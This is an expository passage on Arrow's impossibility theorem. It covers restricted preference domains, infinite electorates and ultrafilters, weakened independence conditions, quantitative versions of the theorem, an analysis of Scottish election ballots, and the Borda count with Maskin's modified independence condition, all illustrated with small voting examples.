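Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are choosing only between a clinic and a library. Majority rule respects their unanimous preferences and has no dictator. It always produces an ordering, because a cycle needs at least three alternatives. IIA holds automatically, because any two profiles that agree on the only pair are identical.

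Any two of the voters are decisive, but the proof of Arrow's theorem cannot derive a dictatorship from this, because each step in the field expansion lemma replaces one of the two alternatives with a third, and only two exist here.

Many other rules also satisfy Arrow's conditions. If nobody is ever indifferent and ties in the social ranking are not allowed, three voters can divide over the two projects in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Weak Pareto fixes the result at the two unanimous profiles, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 rules, only three of which are dictatorships. With a third project, only the three dictatorships remain, as the proof of Arrow's theorem showed.

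A group with three options cannot avoid the theorem by voting on two at a time. In Condorcet's profile, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the group first votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with A against C, B wins.

### Single-peaked preferences

Preferences are single-peaked if the alternatives can be arranged on a line so that each person has a favourite and, on either side of it, likes alternatives less the farther they are from it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three bears must agree on the temperature of a shared pot of porridge.

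| Bear | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papa | hot | warm | cold |
| Mama | cold | warm | hot |
| Baby | warm | hot | cold |

Warm beats both hot and cold by two votes to one, and hot beats cold by the same margin, so majority rule ranks them warm, hot, cold. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority rule always produces an ordering if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The top alternative is the favourite of the median voter, whose favourite has as many other voters' favourites on one side as on the other. In this case the median voter is Baby.

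If cold beats warm, it also beats hot. Every bear who prefers cold to warm also prefers cold to hot, because hot is even farther from that bear's favourite. So there can't be a cycle in which cold beats warm, warm beats hot and hot beats cold. The same reasoning, starting from hot, rules out the opposite cycle.

The contraction lemma fails for a related reason. When there are people outside a decisive group, the proof splits the group using the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle, and each alternative comes last in one of them. But nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle alternative last, so this profile cannot occur.

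The proof can still split the whole population, because that group has no outsiders. For example, it can separate Mama, who ranks the options cold, warm, hot, from Papa and Baby, who both rank them warm, hot, cold. Under majority rule, Papa and Baby win. Splitting Papa from Baby would require the missing profile, so the proof stops with a decisive group of two.

With an even number of voters, majority rule may not produce an ordering. If Papa leaves, cold ties with both warm and hot, although Mama and Baby both prefer warm to hot. Hervé Moulin solved this by adding a phantom voter, a fictitious person whose ranking never changes. If the phantom always ranks the options hot, warm, cold, the result is again warm, hot, cold. IIA still holds because the phantom's ranking is fixed, and weak Pareto holds as long as real voters outnumber phantoms.

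Phantoms can also favour one end of the line. Suppose all three bears vote, along with two phantoms who always prefer colder porridge. Any one bear can get a colder option ranked above a hotter one, but ranking a hotter option above a colder one takes all three. If preferences were unrestricted, field expansion would turn each bear's power to rank cold above warm into power over every pair.

Le Breton and Weymark's survey *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (2002) reports a result by Ehlers and Storcken that explains the difference. When preferences are single-peaked, power spreads in only one direction along the line. A group with power over (cold, warm) also has it over (cold, hot) and (warm, hot), but this does not give it power to put a hotter option above a colder one.

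### Free triples

Arrow's theorem needs much less variety in preferences than an unrestricted domain provides. A free triple is a set of three alternatives that people can rank in any combination of ways. Single-peaked preferences allow no free triples, because nobody can rank the middle alternative last.

Under IIA, society's ranking of a free triple depends only on how individuals rank those three alternatives, so by Arrow's theorem some person must dictate over the triple. If another free triple shares two of these alternatives, the same person must dictate over it too, because two dictators could disagree about the shared pair.

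Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite used such chains in 1979 to generalise Arrow's theorem. They assumed that everyone has the same set of permissible rankings. The ranking of some pairs may be fixed in advance, but at least two pairs must be unfixed, and chains of overlapping free triples must connect all the unfixed pairs. Any rule that satisfies IIA and weak Pareto then has a dictator.

A single free triple is not enough to guarantee a dictator. Suppose Ana and Ben can rank a clinic, a library and a park in any way, but Ana always ranks a pool above all three and Ben always ranks it below them. A rule could copy Ana's ranking of the first three projects and always put the pool last. It satisfies IIA, and it satisfies weak Pareto because Ana and Ben never agree about the pool. Ana is not a dictator, since she wants the pool first. Ben is not a dictator either, since the rule follows Ana's ranking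 of the other three projects.

Le Breton and Weymark note that Blau's correction of Arrow's original theorem relied on a similar example. Arrow had assumed only a free triple, which does not rule out a case like this one.

### Economic preferences

Economists often assume that people prefer more of a good to less, or care only about what they themselves receive. These assumptions exclude many preference profiles, but Le Breton and Weymark find that the remaining profiles are usually varied enough for an impossibility theorem to hold. The table shows when a non-dictatorial social welfare function can satisfy IIA and weak Pareto.

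| Alternatives | Permitted preferences | Is such a rule possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Positions on a line | Single-peaked | Yes |
| Policies with two or more dimensions | The closer to a person's ideal point, the better | No |
| Amounts of two or more public goods | More is better, and a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse one | No |
| Amounts of two public goods | More is better, and each person trades one good for the other at a constant rate | Yes |
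| Amounts of three or more public goods | As in the row above | No |
| Private goods, and people may receive nothing | Selfish, and more is better | Yes, but one person has almost total power |
| Private goods, and everyone receives something | Selfish, and more is better | No |
| One object for each of three people | Selfish | Yes |
| One object for each of four or more people | Selfish | No |

The second row shows that Black's result depends on having only one dimension. Suppose policies differ in both police spending and school spending, and people prefer policies closer to their ideal point. If three policies lie on a circle, someone whose ideal point is at the centre is indifferent among them, and moving that point slightly can produce any other ranking. The three policies are therefore a free triple, and chains of such triples connect every pair of policies.

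With two public goods and constant trade-off rates, people's preferences differ only in the rate. Society can copy the ranking of whoever has the median rate. This is not a dictatorship because the median person changes from one profile to another. However, Redekop showed that sets of preferences over two or more public goods avoid the impossibility only if they are very small in a topological sense, meaning they contain little diversity.

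With private goods, whether people may receive nothing makes a difference. Kim Border described a rule for two people that first sorts allocations into four classes and ranks the classes in this order:

1. Both people receive something, and person 2's preferences decide.
2. Only person 1 receives something, and person 1's preferences decide.
3. Only person 2 receives something, and person 2's preferences decide.
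4. Nobody receives anything.

This rule satisfies IIA and weak Pareto. Person 2 is not a dictator, because society ranks the second class above the third, while person 2 prefers the third to the second. But person 2 decides every comparison between alternatives that give both people something. If every alternative must give both people something, only the first class remains and person 2 is a dictator.

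Border's rule also gives no best way to divide a fixed stock of goods. As long as person 1 has something left, transferring a little more to person 2 is a social improvement, but taking everything from person 1 moves the allocation into a lower class.

When three people each receive one of three objects, the six possible assignments form two sets of three, and within each set nobody receives the same object twice. Each set is therefore a free triple and must have a dictator, but the two dictators can be different people. Society can rank every assignment in one set above every assignment in the other without violating weak Pareto, because any two assignments from different sets give somebody the same object. With four or more people, free triples link the sets, so one person must dictate over all of them.

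An impossibility can occur even without free triples. If two people divide fixed amounts of two goods, one person's gain is the other's loss, so no three allocations are free for both people. Bordes, Campbell and Le Breton proved that a dictator still exists if both people always receive some of each good. Their proof links triples that are free for only one person.

That result depends on people being able to have different tastes. If everyone always has the same preferences over their own consumption, society can rank an equal division first and follow person 1 on everything else. Ranking it first never violates weak Pareto, because with identical tastes no other division is better for everyone. Person 1 is not a dictator, because they would prefer a larger share to an equal one.

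Le Breton and Weymark conclude from the results for private and public goods that restricting preferences "does not provide a satisfactory way of avoiding Arrow's dilemma". They find more possibilities when society chooses directly from menus instead of ranking all the alternatives. Suppose every menu is a whole region of two-dimensional policies, and people prefer policies closer to their ideal point. A person's ranking within one region determines their ideal point, and therefore their whole ranking. Two different profiles can never agree on a menu, so the choice version of IIA has no effect.

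### Infinite electorates

Economists sometimes study infinite populations, for example when they include all future generations. In 1970, Peter Fishburn proved that Arrow's other conditions are consistent if there are infinitely many people. Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, notes that Blau apparently knew this by 1960 but never published a proof.

The contraction lemma still holds, but the process it describes need not end. If the people are numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., the group of everyone from person 2 onwards might be decisive, then the group of everyone from person 3 onwards, and so on. Each group leaves out one more person than the one before, so nobody belongs to all of them.

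Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, showed that under Arrow's conditions the decisive groups always form a structure called an ultrafilter. This is a collection of groups, which we can call winning groups, with four properties:

- The empty group does not win.
- Adding people to a winning group produces another winning group.
- The overlap of two winning groups also wins.
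- For any group, either it wins or the group of everyone outside it does.

Majority rule among three people lacks the overlap property, because Ana and Ben together can win, as can Ben and Cara, but Ben alone cannot. Sen's no-objection rule lacks the last property, because neither Ana alone nor Ben and Cara together can win against opposition. Arrow's conditions imply both properties. The proof of the oligarchy theorem showed that the overlap of two decisive groups is decisive, and applying the contraction lemma to the whole population shows that either a group or its complement is decisive.

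One kind of ultrafilter consists of all the groups that contain a particular person, who is then a dictator. In a finite population, repeated splitting shows that every ultrafilter is of this kind, which gives Arrow's theorem again. An infinite population also has free ultrafilters, in which no single person wins. No finite group wins either, since repeatedly splitting it would lead to a winning individual. So every group that leaves out only finitely many people wins.

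According to *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009), Bengt Hansson proved in 1976 that the connection works in both directions, so every ultrafilter is also the collection of decisive groups for some rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions other than non-dictatorship. One such rule ranks x at least as high as y whenever the group of people who do so belongs to the ultrafilter.

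| Requirement | Why the rule satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Either the people who rank x at least as high as y win, or the others do, and they all prefer y |
| Transitivity | If the people who rank x at least as high as y win, and so do those who rank y at least as high as z, their overlap wins, and everyone in it ranks x at least as high as z |
| IIA | The result depends only on how people rank x and y |
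| Weak Pareto | The whole population wins and the empty group does not |
| Non-dictatorship | In a free ultrafilter, no single person wins |

### Why nobody can write these rules down

A rule based on a free ultrafilter must specify whether the even-numbered or the odd-numbered people win when the two groups disagree. It must do the same for every division of the population into two infinite groups, and these choices must be consistent with one another. For example, if the even-numbered people win and so do those whose numbers are divisible by three, then those whose numbers are divisible by six must also win.

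The proof that such a collection exists uses the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that can guarantee an object exists without describing it. Eastaugh explains that the other standard axioms are not enough to prove that free ultrafilters exist. Given those axioms, Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to the claim that every infinite set has a free ultrafilter. So nobody can define a non-dictatorial rule for an infinite population with unrestricted preferences and prove from those axioms alone that it works.

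Restricting the profiles to ones that a computer could describe does not generally make a non-dictatorial rule computable. Mihara studied numbered populations in which a program can determine who belongs to each group. He showed that a method for computing a non-dictatorial rule could also determine whether any given program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve.

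If preferences are restricted further, so that all but finitely many people hold the same view on each pair of alternatives, society can simply adopt that view. This rule is easy to compute, but it works only because the restriction excludes hard cases, such as the even-numbered people disagreeing with the odd-numbered people.

Eastaugh also considers societies with a countable list of possible groups and profiles. For these, proving Fishburn's theorem requires assumptions only as strong as those needed for the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, a standard result in mathematical analysis. It is therefore hardest to write down a rule when every possible group and profile is included.

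### Invisible dictators

Kirman and Sondermann argued that these rules are still dictatorial in a sense. Each actual person corresponds to the ultrafilter of all groups containing that person. We can treat each free ultrafilter as an imaginary person who belongs to exactly its winning groups. Society then follows the preferences of this imaginary person, whom Kirman and Sondermann call an "invisible dictator". *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters* (2016) places these dictators in the Stone–Čech compactification, a space formed by adding a point to the original population for each free ultrafilter.

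The ultrafilter properties also show how concentrated power remains. If we sort the numbered people into a thousand groups by the last three digits of their numbers, repeatedly splitting the population shows that exactly one group is decisive, and the other 999 together cannot stop it. If we sort by the last six digits, one group out of a million has the same power.

In *Social Choice with Infinite Populations Construction of a Rule and Impossibility Results*, Chichilnisky and Heal (1997) reached a similar result in a framework requiring social choices to vary continuously with preferences. They constructed rules for infinite populations that are non-dictatorial but are limits of dictatorial rules.

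Bossert and Suzumura point out, however, that describing a rule in terms of an invisible dictator does not make it dictatorial, because that dictator is not a member of the population. The rest of the population can overrule any finite group, and under the rule constructed above, exchanging the rankings of finitely many people never changes the result.

Exchanging infinitely many rankings can change the social preference. Suppose all odd-numbered people prefer x to y and all even-numbered people prefer y to x. If each odd-numbered person swaps rankings with the next person, the two groups exchange preferences. Exactly one of the groups is decisive, so the social preference must reverse. Therefore, no rule that satisfies IIA and weak Pareto in this setting can treat people alike under every exchange of rankings.

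## Weaker independence conditions that still lead to impossibility

All the theorems so far use the full IIA condition. Weaker versions let a few more preferences count or tolerate small changes in the social ranking. Some of these versions still imply full IIA. Others allow new rules, but these usually involve a veto, a specially favoured alternative or many ties.

### Independence for larger sets

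In 1971 Julian Blau studied a version of independence that applies to sets of a fixed size, m. If two profiles agree on how everyone ranks the members of any set of m alternatives, society must rank those members the same way in both. When m is 2, this is IIA. Blau proved that the condition is no weaker for larger m, provided that m is smaller than the total number of alternatives, even though with m equal to 3 it appears to let society's ranking of a clinic and a library depend on where people rank a park.

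Suppose there are four projects (a clinic, a library, a park and a pool) and the rule satisfies independence for sets of three. Let P and Q be any two profiles in which each person ranks the clinic against the library the same way in P as in Q. We can construct an intermediate profile, R, in which each person ranks the clinic, library and park as in P, and the clinic, library and pool as in Q.

| Voter | P | R | Q |
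|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | park, clinic, library, pool | park, clinic, pool, library | clinic, pool, library, park |
| Ben | library, park, pool, clinic | pool, library, park, clinic | pool, library, clinic, park |

R always exists because the two sets of three share only the clinic and the library, and P and Q agree on those. P and R agree on the clinic, library and park, so society ranks the clinic against the library the same way at both. It also ranks them the same way at R and Q, which agree on the clinic, library and pool. Society therefore ranks the clinic against the library the same way at P and Q, as IIA requires.

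The same construction shows that independence for sets of m alternatives implies independence for sets of m − 1, as long as at least two alternatives lie outside the smaller set. If m equals the total number of alternatives, every method satisfies the condition, including the points method, because two profiles that agree on all the alternatives are identical.

The proof also needs R to be a permissible profile. Kruger and Sanver, in *Restricting the domain allows for weaker independence*, give a case where it never is. People may hold only these six rankings of four alternatives:

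- B, A, C, D
- C, A, B, D
- C, D, B, A
- B, D, C, A
- A, D, B, C
- D, A, C, B

In this domain, any three of the four alternatives appear in each of the six possible orders exactly once. A person's ranking of three alternatives therefore determines where that person puts the fourth, and two profiles that agree on three alternatives must be identical. Every rule, including the points method, thus satisfies independence for sets of three, so Blau's weakening does avoid Arrow's result here. But every set of three is also a free triple, so a rule that satisfies IIA and weak Pareto still has a dictator.

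### Ignoring at least one alternative

Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly weakened IIA further. Call a set of alternatives sufficient for x and y if individual rankings of that set determine how society ranks x and y. Under IIA, the pair itself is always sufficient. Mintz-Woo (2010), in *Independence Weakening in Judgment Aggregation*, sets out two weaker conditions from their work:

- Independence of some alternatives: for every pair, some set that leaves out at least one alternative is sufficient.
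- Weakest independence: this holds for at least one pair.

The sufficient set can differ from pair to pair, which allows new rules. Add a school to the four projects, and suppose society copies Ana's ranking if Cara prefers the school to the pool, and Ben's ranking otherwise. Comparing the clinic with the library requires people's rankings of the clinic, library, school and pool, but not the park. For every other pair, at least one project can likewise be ignored. The rule always returns an ordering, satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator. Campbell and Kelly (2000), in *Information and preference aggregation*, concluded that even a small relaxation of IIA "opens a floodgate of possibilities" for such rules.

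But this rule gives the school and the pool a special role. Campbell and Kelly's examples also single out an alternative, and they suggested that the status quo or an equal division of goods might sometimes deserve this role. Mintz-Woo finds this hard to defend, because the purpose of aggregating preferences is to determine which alternative should stand out.

A requirement of neutrality excludes these rules, and then even weakest independence is too strong. With 100 alternatives, a rule satisfies weakest independence if just one of the 4,950 pairs can ignore just one of the other 98 alternatives. Campbell and Kelly showed in 2007 that this already excludes every non-dictatorial social welfare function that satisfies weak Pareto on an unrestricted domain and treats both voters and alternatives alike. In the proof that Mintz-Woo presents, neutrality alone is enough to bring back IIA:

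1. Any sufficient set for x and y must contain both. Suppose it left out x. If everyone ranks x first and y second, and then everyone swaps them, no ranking within the set changes. But weak Pareto requires the social ranking of x and y to reverse.
2. By weakest independence, some pair can therefore ignore some third alternative. By neutrality, every pair can ignore any third alternative.
3. If two sets are sufficient for x and y, so is their overlap. The proof is Blau's, with an intermediate profile that matches one profile on the first set and the other profile on the second.
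4. For each third alternative, the set of everything else is sufficient for x and y. The overlap of all these sets is just x and y, so IIA holds, and Arrow's theorem gives a dictator.

The third step also explains why Blau's condition is equivalent to IIA while independence of some alternatives is not. Blau requires every set of m alternatives to be sufficient for the pairs inside it, so the intersection of all the sufficient sets for a pair is the pair itself. Under the rule that consults Cara, every sufficient set for the clinic and the library contains the school and the pool, so the intersection of those sets does too.

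Without neutrality, weakest independence is compatible with treating voters alike. For example, society could rank the clinic, library and park by the points method, ignoring the pool. It could then place the pool immediately below the lowest-ranked project that everyone prefers to it, or first if there is none. Any project that everyone prefers to the pool scores more points than any project that everyone ranks below the pool, so the pool always ends up between them and the rule satisfies weak Pareto.

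This rule fails independence of some alternatives because its ranking of the pool relative to the clinic can depend on all four projects. Campbell and Kelly conjectured that no rule satisfying independence of some alternatives, weak Pareto and unrestricted domain can treat voters alike. In *Pareto, Anonymity, and Independence*, they proved the conjecture for four alternatives and an even number of voters.

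### Forbidding only reversals

In *Twitching Weak Dictators*, Baigent (1987) studied a different weakening, which Donald Campbell had proposed in 1976. If society strictly prefers x to y at one profile, it may treat them as tied at another where each person ranks the pair as before, but it may not prefer y to x. This still excludes the points method, under which moving a third alternative can reverse the social ranking of x and y.

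Baigent argued that under a weaker independence condition, weak Pareto and an unrestricted domain, some individual must have a veto over every pair. Relaxing transitivity to quasi-transitivity also replaces the dictator with people who have only vetoes.

Baigent stated the theorem for three or more alternatives, but it needs at least four. Coban and Sanver, in *Social Choice without the Pareto Principle under Weak Independence*, credit the correction to Campbell and Kelly. For a counterexample with three alternatives, suppose three voters with strict preferences use majority rule, but treat all three alternatives as tied whenever the majorities form a cycle. Society either follows the majority on a pair or declares a tie, so it never reverses a strict preference unless a voter changes their mind about that pair. Any two voters can overrule the third, so nobody has a veto.

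Weak Pareto holds too. Suppose everyone prefers x to y, while majorities prefer y to z and z to x. Two majorities always share a voter, and by transitivity that voter would prefer y to x, contradicting the assumption. So a majority cycle among three alternatives never includes a unanimous preference.

A cycle among four alternatives can include one.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
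| Ana | clinic | library | park | pool |
| Ben | library | park | pool | clinic |
| Cara | park | pool | clinic | library |

Majorities prefer the clinic to the library, the library to the park, the park to the pool, and the pool to the clinic. Everyone prefers the park to the pool, so declaring a four-way tie would violate weak Pareto.

This profile also shows how the veto arises. Suppose Ana and Ben can jointly block, meaning that whenever both prefer one project to another, society ranks the first at least as high as the second. Society then ranks the library at least as high as the park. By weak Pareto it ranks the park above the pool, so it must rank the library above the pool. It must also compare the clinic with the pool.

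- If it ranks the clinic higher, Ana has prevailed alone, because Ben and Cara prefer the pool.
- If it ranks the pool at least as high, the library must be above the clinic, and Ben has prevailed alone.

Whoever prevailed did so at only one profile, but Baigent's condition then rules out the opposite result at every profile where people divide in the same way over that pair. Field expansion extends this blocking power to every pair. Each step combines a blocked comparison with a unanimous one to get a strict social preference, which cannot be reversed at any other profile where people have the same preferences over that pair. In a larger population, the argument continues until one person has a veto. The fourth alternative is essential because a group that can only block may get just a tie, and the proof needs a unanimous preference to turn that tie into a strict ranking.

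Coban and Sanver avoid the veto by also weakening the Pareto condition. When everyone prefers x to y, they require only that society rank x at least as high as y. Majority rule with cycles turned into ties then satisfies the conditions for any number of alternatives, and it treats all voters and all alternatives alike.

They also show that, when individual preferences are strict, the social welfare functions satisfying Baigent's condition are exactly those that can be built from an aggregation rule satisfying IIA, even one that produces cycles. The construction turns the rule's result at each profile into an ordering by changing some strict preferences into ties, without reversing any strict preference or breaking any tie.

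This way of avoiding impossibility depends on ties that people may not want. At the profile above, society treats the park and the pool as equally good even though all three voters prefer the park. The null rule, which ties all the alternatives, also satisfies both of Coban and Sanver's conditions. They conjecture that majority rule needs the fewest added ties of any non-dictatorial rule, but leave the question open. With three voters and three alternatives, majority rule produces a cycle at only 12 of the 216 strict profiles.

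Another approach is to weaken both IIA and the requirement that social preference be an ordering. In *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, Holliday and Kelley (2021) propose a condition on how rules compare candidates that is weaker than IIA but stronger than Baigent's condition. They show that weakening both assumptions in this way avoids the impossibility theorems, but weakening only one does not.

### How much of independence Wilson's theorem uses

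Wilson's theorem, which does not assume weak Pareto, also holds under a condition weaker than IIA. Tanaka replaces IIA with a condition called monotonicity, which has a normal form and an inverse form. In the normal form, if society prefers x to y at some profile, it must also prefer x to y at every profile where everyone who preferred x or was indifferent now strictly prefers x, whatever the others now prefer. The inverse form considers the same change in individual preferences, but requires that if society prefers y to x at the first profile, it also prefers y to x at the second. A rule has to satisfy one of the two forms.

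Given an unrestricted domain and the strong form of non-imposition, a social welfare function satisfies monotonicity if and only if it has a dictator or an inverse dictator. Monotonicity is weaker than IIA because it imposes no requirement at a profile where someone who supported x becomes indifferent. For example, a dictatorship that breaks the dictator's ties with the points method satisfies monotonicity but violates IIA.

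Since monotonicity is equivalent to the theorem's conclusion, someone who rejects dictators and inverse dictators has no reason to assume it. It is useful because it identifies the part of IIA that produces them, much as decisiveness coherence did for transitivity. The theorem does not need IIA's restriction on how society ranks alternatives between which a dictator is indifferent. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives revisited* (Cato 2014) examines the related question of what information IIA lets a rule use. It introduces a more general notion of independence and characterises what the pairwise condition implies.

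### Rules that almost satisfy Arrow's conditions

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that a non-dictatorial rule fails at one or more profiles. If ten voters independently choose among the six strict rankings of three alternatives, each with equal probability, any given profile has about a one in 60 million chance of occurring. With 100 voters the probability is about 10⁻⁷⁸. A rule that failed so rarely would be good enough for any practical purpose.

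Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem*, showed that many rules cannot come this close. The theorem assumes three alternatives, random voters as above, and a balanced rule that satisfies IIA exactly but may produce cycles. A rule is balanced if, for each pair, society is equally likely to prefer either alternative. If such a rule produces a cycle with probability less than ε, it agrees with a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship on all but a share Kε of profiles, where the constant K is the same for any number of voters. According to *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2010), Kalai calculated the probability of a cycle with a formula related to the Fourier–Walsh expansion, which writes a voting rule as a sum of simple components.

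*A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020) notes that Guilbaud studied how often cycles occur before Kalai did, but only under pairwise majority. With three alternatives, the probability of a majority cycle approaches about 8.8% as the number of random voters grows. Kalai conjectured that majority rule minimises the probability of a cycle among balanced rules that give no voter much influence, and later work proved this.

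The assumption of balance matters. Suppose 21 voters choose between the clinic and the library by majority, and society ranks the park above another project only if every voter does. This rule satisfies IIA and weak Pareto, treats voters alike and has no dictator. A cycle requires all 21 voters to prefer the park to one of the other projects, which happens in fewer than one in a million profiles. The rule is far from a dictatorship, but it agrees on almost all profiles with the rule that always puts the park last.

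*A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) therefore compares rules with everything on Wilson's list, not just with dictatorships. It keeps exact IIA and random voters with strict rankings, but drops balance and allows any number of alternatives, k. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0, independent of the number of voters, such that any rule whose results fail to be transitive with probability less than δ agrees, on all but at most a share k²ε of profiles, with some rule that satisfies IIA and always gives an ordering.

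Mossel's proof uses a voter's influence on a pair of alternatives, which is the probability that changing the voter's ranking of the pair would change society's ranking of it. In Barberà's proof of Arrow's theorem, a cycle is possible when two voters are each pivotal for a different pair. Mossel shows that if two voters each have influence greater than ε on a different pair, a cycle has probability at least ε^C/36, for some constant C. If only one voter has much influence, the rule either produces cycles noticeably often or is close to a dictatorship. If no voter has much influence, cycles occur noticeably often unless some alternative is almost always ranked first or last.

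Mossel's formula for δ is exp(−C/ε²¹), where C is again a positive constant. For three alternatives, guaranteeing 90% agreement would require the probability of a cycle to be below exp(−C × 10⁴¹), so the result has no practical use for rules that produce cycles at any observable rate. Mossel expected that a much better bound was possible, and *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* improves δ to a constant times ε³ for three alternatives.

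These theorems require IIA and let transitivity fail occasionally. Mossel and Tamuz report that a similar conclusion holds when the rule always gives an ordering and IIA fails occasionally. To see why, suppose there are three alternatives and, for each pair, some function of people's rankings of that pair gives the social result at all but 1% of profiles. Together, the three functions define a new rule that satisfies IIA exactly and agrees with the original on at least 97% of profiles, so it gives an ordering on at least those profiles. If the errors are small enough, Mossel's theorem implies that the new rule is close to one on Wilson's list, and the original must then be close to that same rule.

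These results depend on how likely voters are to hold each ranking. Mossel extends the theorem to other probability distributions, provided that voters' rankings are independent, every ranking has some chance of occurring, and each ranking is as likely as its reverse. Single-peaked preferences rule out some rankings, so majority rule's success with them does not contradict the theorem.

### Measuring violations in Scottish elections

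Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, measured how badly common voting rules violate independence on actual ballots. They removed one candidate at a time, recounted the ballots, and compared the new ranking with the original order of the remaining candidates. The distance between the two rankings is the number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn one into the other. They added up these distances, divided the total by its largest possible value, and subtracted the result from 1. This gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that no removal changes the order of the others.

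Their data come from 1,070 Scottish local elections, which use the single transferable vote. That method elects candidates who reach a quota, eliminates the weakest and transfers votes to the voters' next choices. Sana and colleagues also applied four points systems to the same ballots. The 2022 election in Renfrewshire Ward 2 had five candidates. Removing one leaves four, and two rankings of four candidates can differ by at most six swaps, so the maximum total over all five removals is 30.

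| Rule | Swaps, out of 30 | Independence score |
|---|---|---|
| Points by position (Borda's rule) | 2 | 0.93 |
| One point for each of a voter's top two | 2 | 0.93 |
| One point for each of a voter's top three | 3 | 0.90 |
| One point for first place only (plurality) | 6 | 0.80 |
| Single transferable vote | 8 | 0.73 |

Plurality and the single transferable vote ranked the five candidates identically, but removing candidates changed the single transferable vote's ranking more. Across the whole dataset, Borda's rule most often had the highest independence score, and elections with more candidates tended to be more stable. Borda's rule also scored well on artificial ballots that Sana and colleagues generated from a statistical model of candidates' strength.

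Sana and colleagues treat a perfect score at every profile as equivalent to IIA. The score depends on removing candidates, so the two are equivalent only if IIA also applies between elections with different candidates. For example, a rule that copies Ana's ranking when there are three candidates and Ben's when there are two satisfies IIA for each set of candidates, but removing one of the three can reverse the order of the other two.

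The ballots also depend on the voting system. Scottish voters often rank only as many candidates as there are seats, and might rank more if lower rankings earned points. The score of 0.93 for Borda's rule measures how far its results move in one real election, while Mossel's theorem concerns how often a rule fails across random profiles, so the score does not mean that Borda's rule is close to a dictatorship. Sana and colleagues prove a version of Arrow's theorem for their scores, but it applies only to rules with a perfect independence score at every profile, so it does not limit how well a non-dictatorial rule can score in practice.

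## Borda's rule and a modified independence condition

The points method in the earlier examples satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except IIA. Economists call it the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With m alternatives, each voter gives m − 1 points to their favourite, m − 2 to the next and so on, down to zero for the last. A voter who ranks x above y therefore gives x one more point than y, plus another for each alternative ranked between x and y.

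### Reversing a result by moving one project

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara rank four projects.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clinic | library | park | pool |
| Ben | library | clinic | park | pool |
| Cara | library | clinic | pool | park |

The library gets 8 points, the clinic 7, the park 2 and the pool 1. Ana then moves the library from second place to last, which lowers its score to 6. The clinic stays at 7 and now ranks above the library. Yet Ana still prefers the clinic to the library, and Ben and Cara still prefer the library to the clinic. This reversal violates IIA and even Baigent's weaker condition, which forbids only reversals.

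For the Borda count, the proof of the field expansion lemma fails at its last line. The rule is defined at the constructed profile Q, satisfies weak Pareto and produces a transitive ranking, so society prefers x to z at Q. But because the rule violates IIA, society need not prefer x to z at the original profile P.

The lemma's conclusion still holds for the Borda count, because the rule treats alternatives alike and extra support never harms an alternative. With m alternatives, a group is decisive exactly when it contains more than (m − 1)/m of the voters, because each member who prefers x to y may give x a lead of only one point, while each outsider may give y a lead of m − 1. A decisive group therefore needs more than two-thirds of the voters when there are three alternatives, and more than nine-tenths when there are ten.

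The contraction lemma fails outright. Suppose Dan joins Ana, Ben and Cara, and there are three projects. Any three of the four voters are then decisive. The proof splits the group of Ana, Ben and Cara into Ana alone and Ben and Cara together.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clinic | library | park |
| Ben | library | park | clinic |
| Cara | library | park | clinic |
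| Dan | park | clinic | library |

The library gets 5 points, the park 4 and the clinic 3. The library finishes above the clinic even though only Ben and Cara prefer it, and the proof uses IIA to infer that these two can always secure that result. But suppose Ben and Cara move the park to last place, while Ana and Dan both rank the projects clinic, park, library. Nobody has changed how they rank the clinic against the library, yet the clinic now wins by 6 points to 4. No group of two is decisive, so the process stops at groups of three.

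### What the alternatives in between reveal

Maskin argues that the Borda count is right to respond to changes in where voters rank a third alternative, because these changes carry information about how strongly people prefer one alternative to another. Suppose 45% of voters rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z. For every hundred voters, x gets 145 points and y gets 110. If the first group switches to x, y, z, its preference for x over y looks weaker because z is no longer between them, and y overtakes x with 155 points.

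To make this precise, Maskin imagines an observer who knows nothing that distinguishes the three alternatives, so every assignment of a person's three utility levels to them is equally likely. Suppose the levels are 10, 6 and 0, and the person prefers x to y. If z is between them, the gap between x and y is 10. If z is below both, the gap is 4, and if z is above both, it is 6. Whatever the levels, the gap is largest when z is in between, so the expected gap is also largest in that case. The observer cannot tell in general whether the gap is larger when z is above both or below both.

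This inference is weaker when the observer knows more about the alternatives. If the observer knows that z is almost identical to x, z's position between x and y reveals little about the strength of the preference. Maskin replies that a society often chooses its rule long before it knows which alternatives the rule will rank.

Maskin therefore replaces IIA with modified independence of irrelevant alternatives (MIIA). Suppose that, in two profiles, each person ranks x and y in the same order and places the same number of alternatives between them. MIIA requires the social ranking of x and y to be the same in both profiles.

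Under the modified condition, the social ranking of x and y may depend on how many alternatives each person puts between them, but not on which ones they are or how many are above or below the pair. For example, "clinic, park, library, pool" and "pool, clinic, park, library" are treated the same when ranking the clinic and the library. According to Holliday and Pacuit, Saari proposed this condition in the 1990s as "Intensity IIA", and a 2020 version of Maskin's condition applied only when the alternatives in between were also the same.

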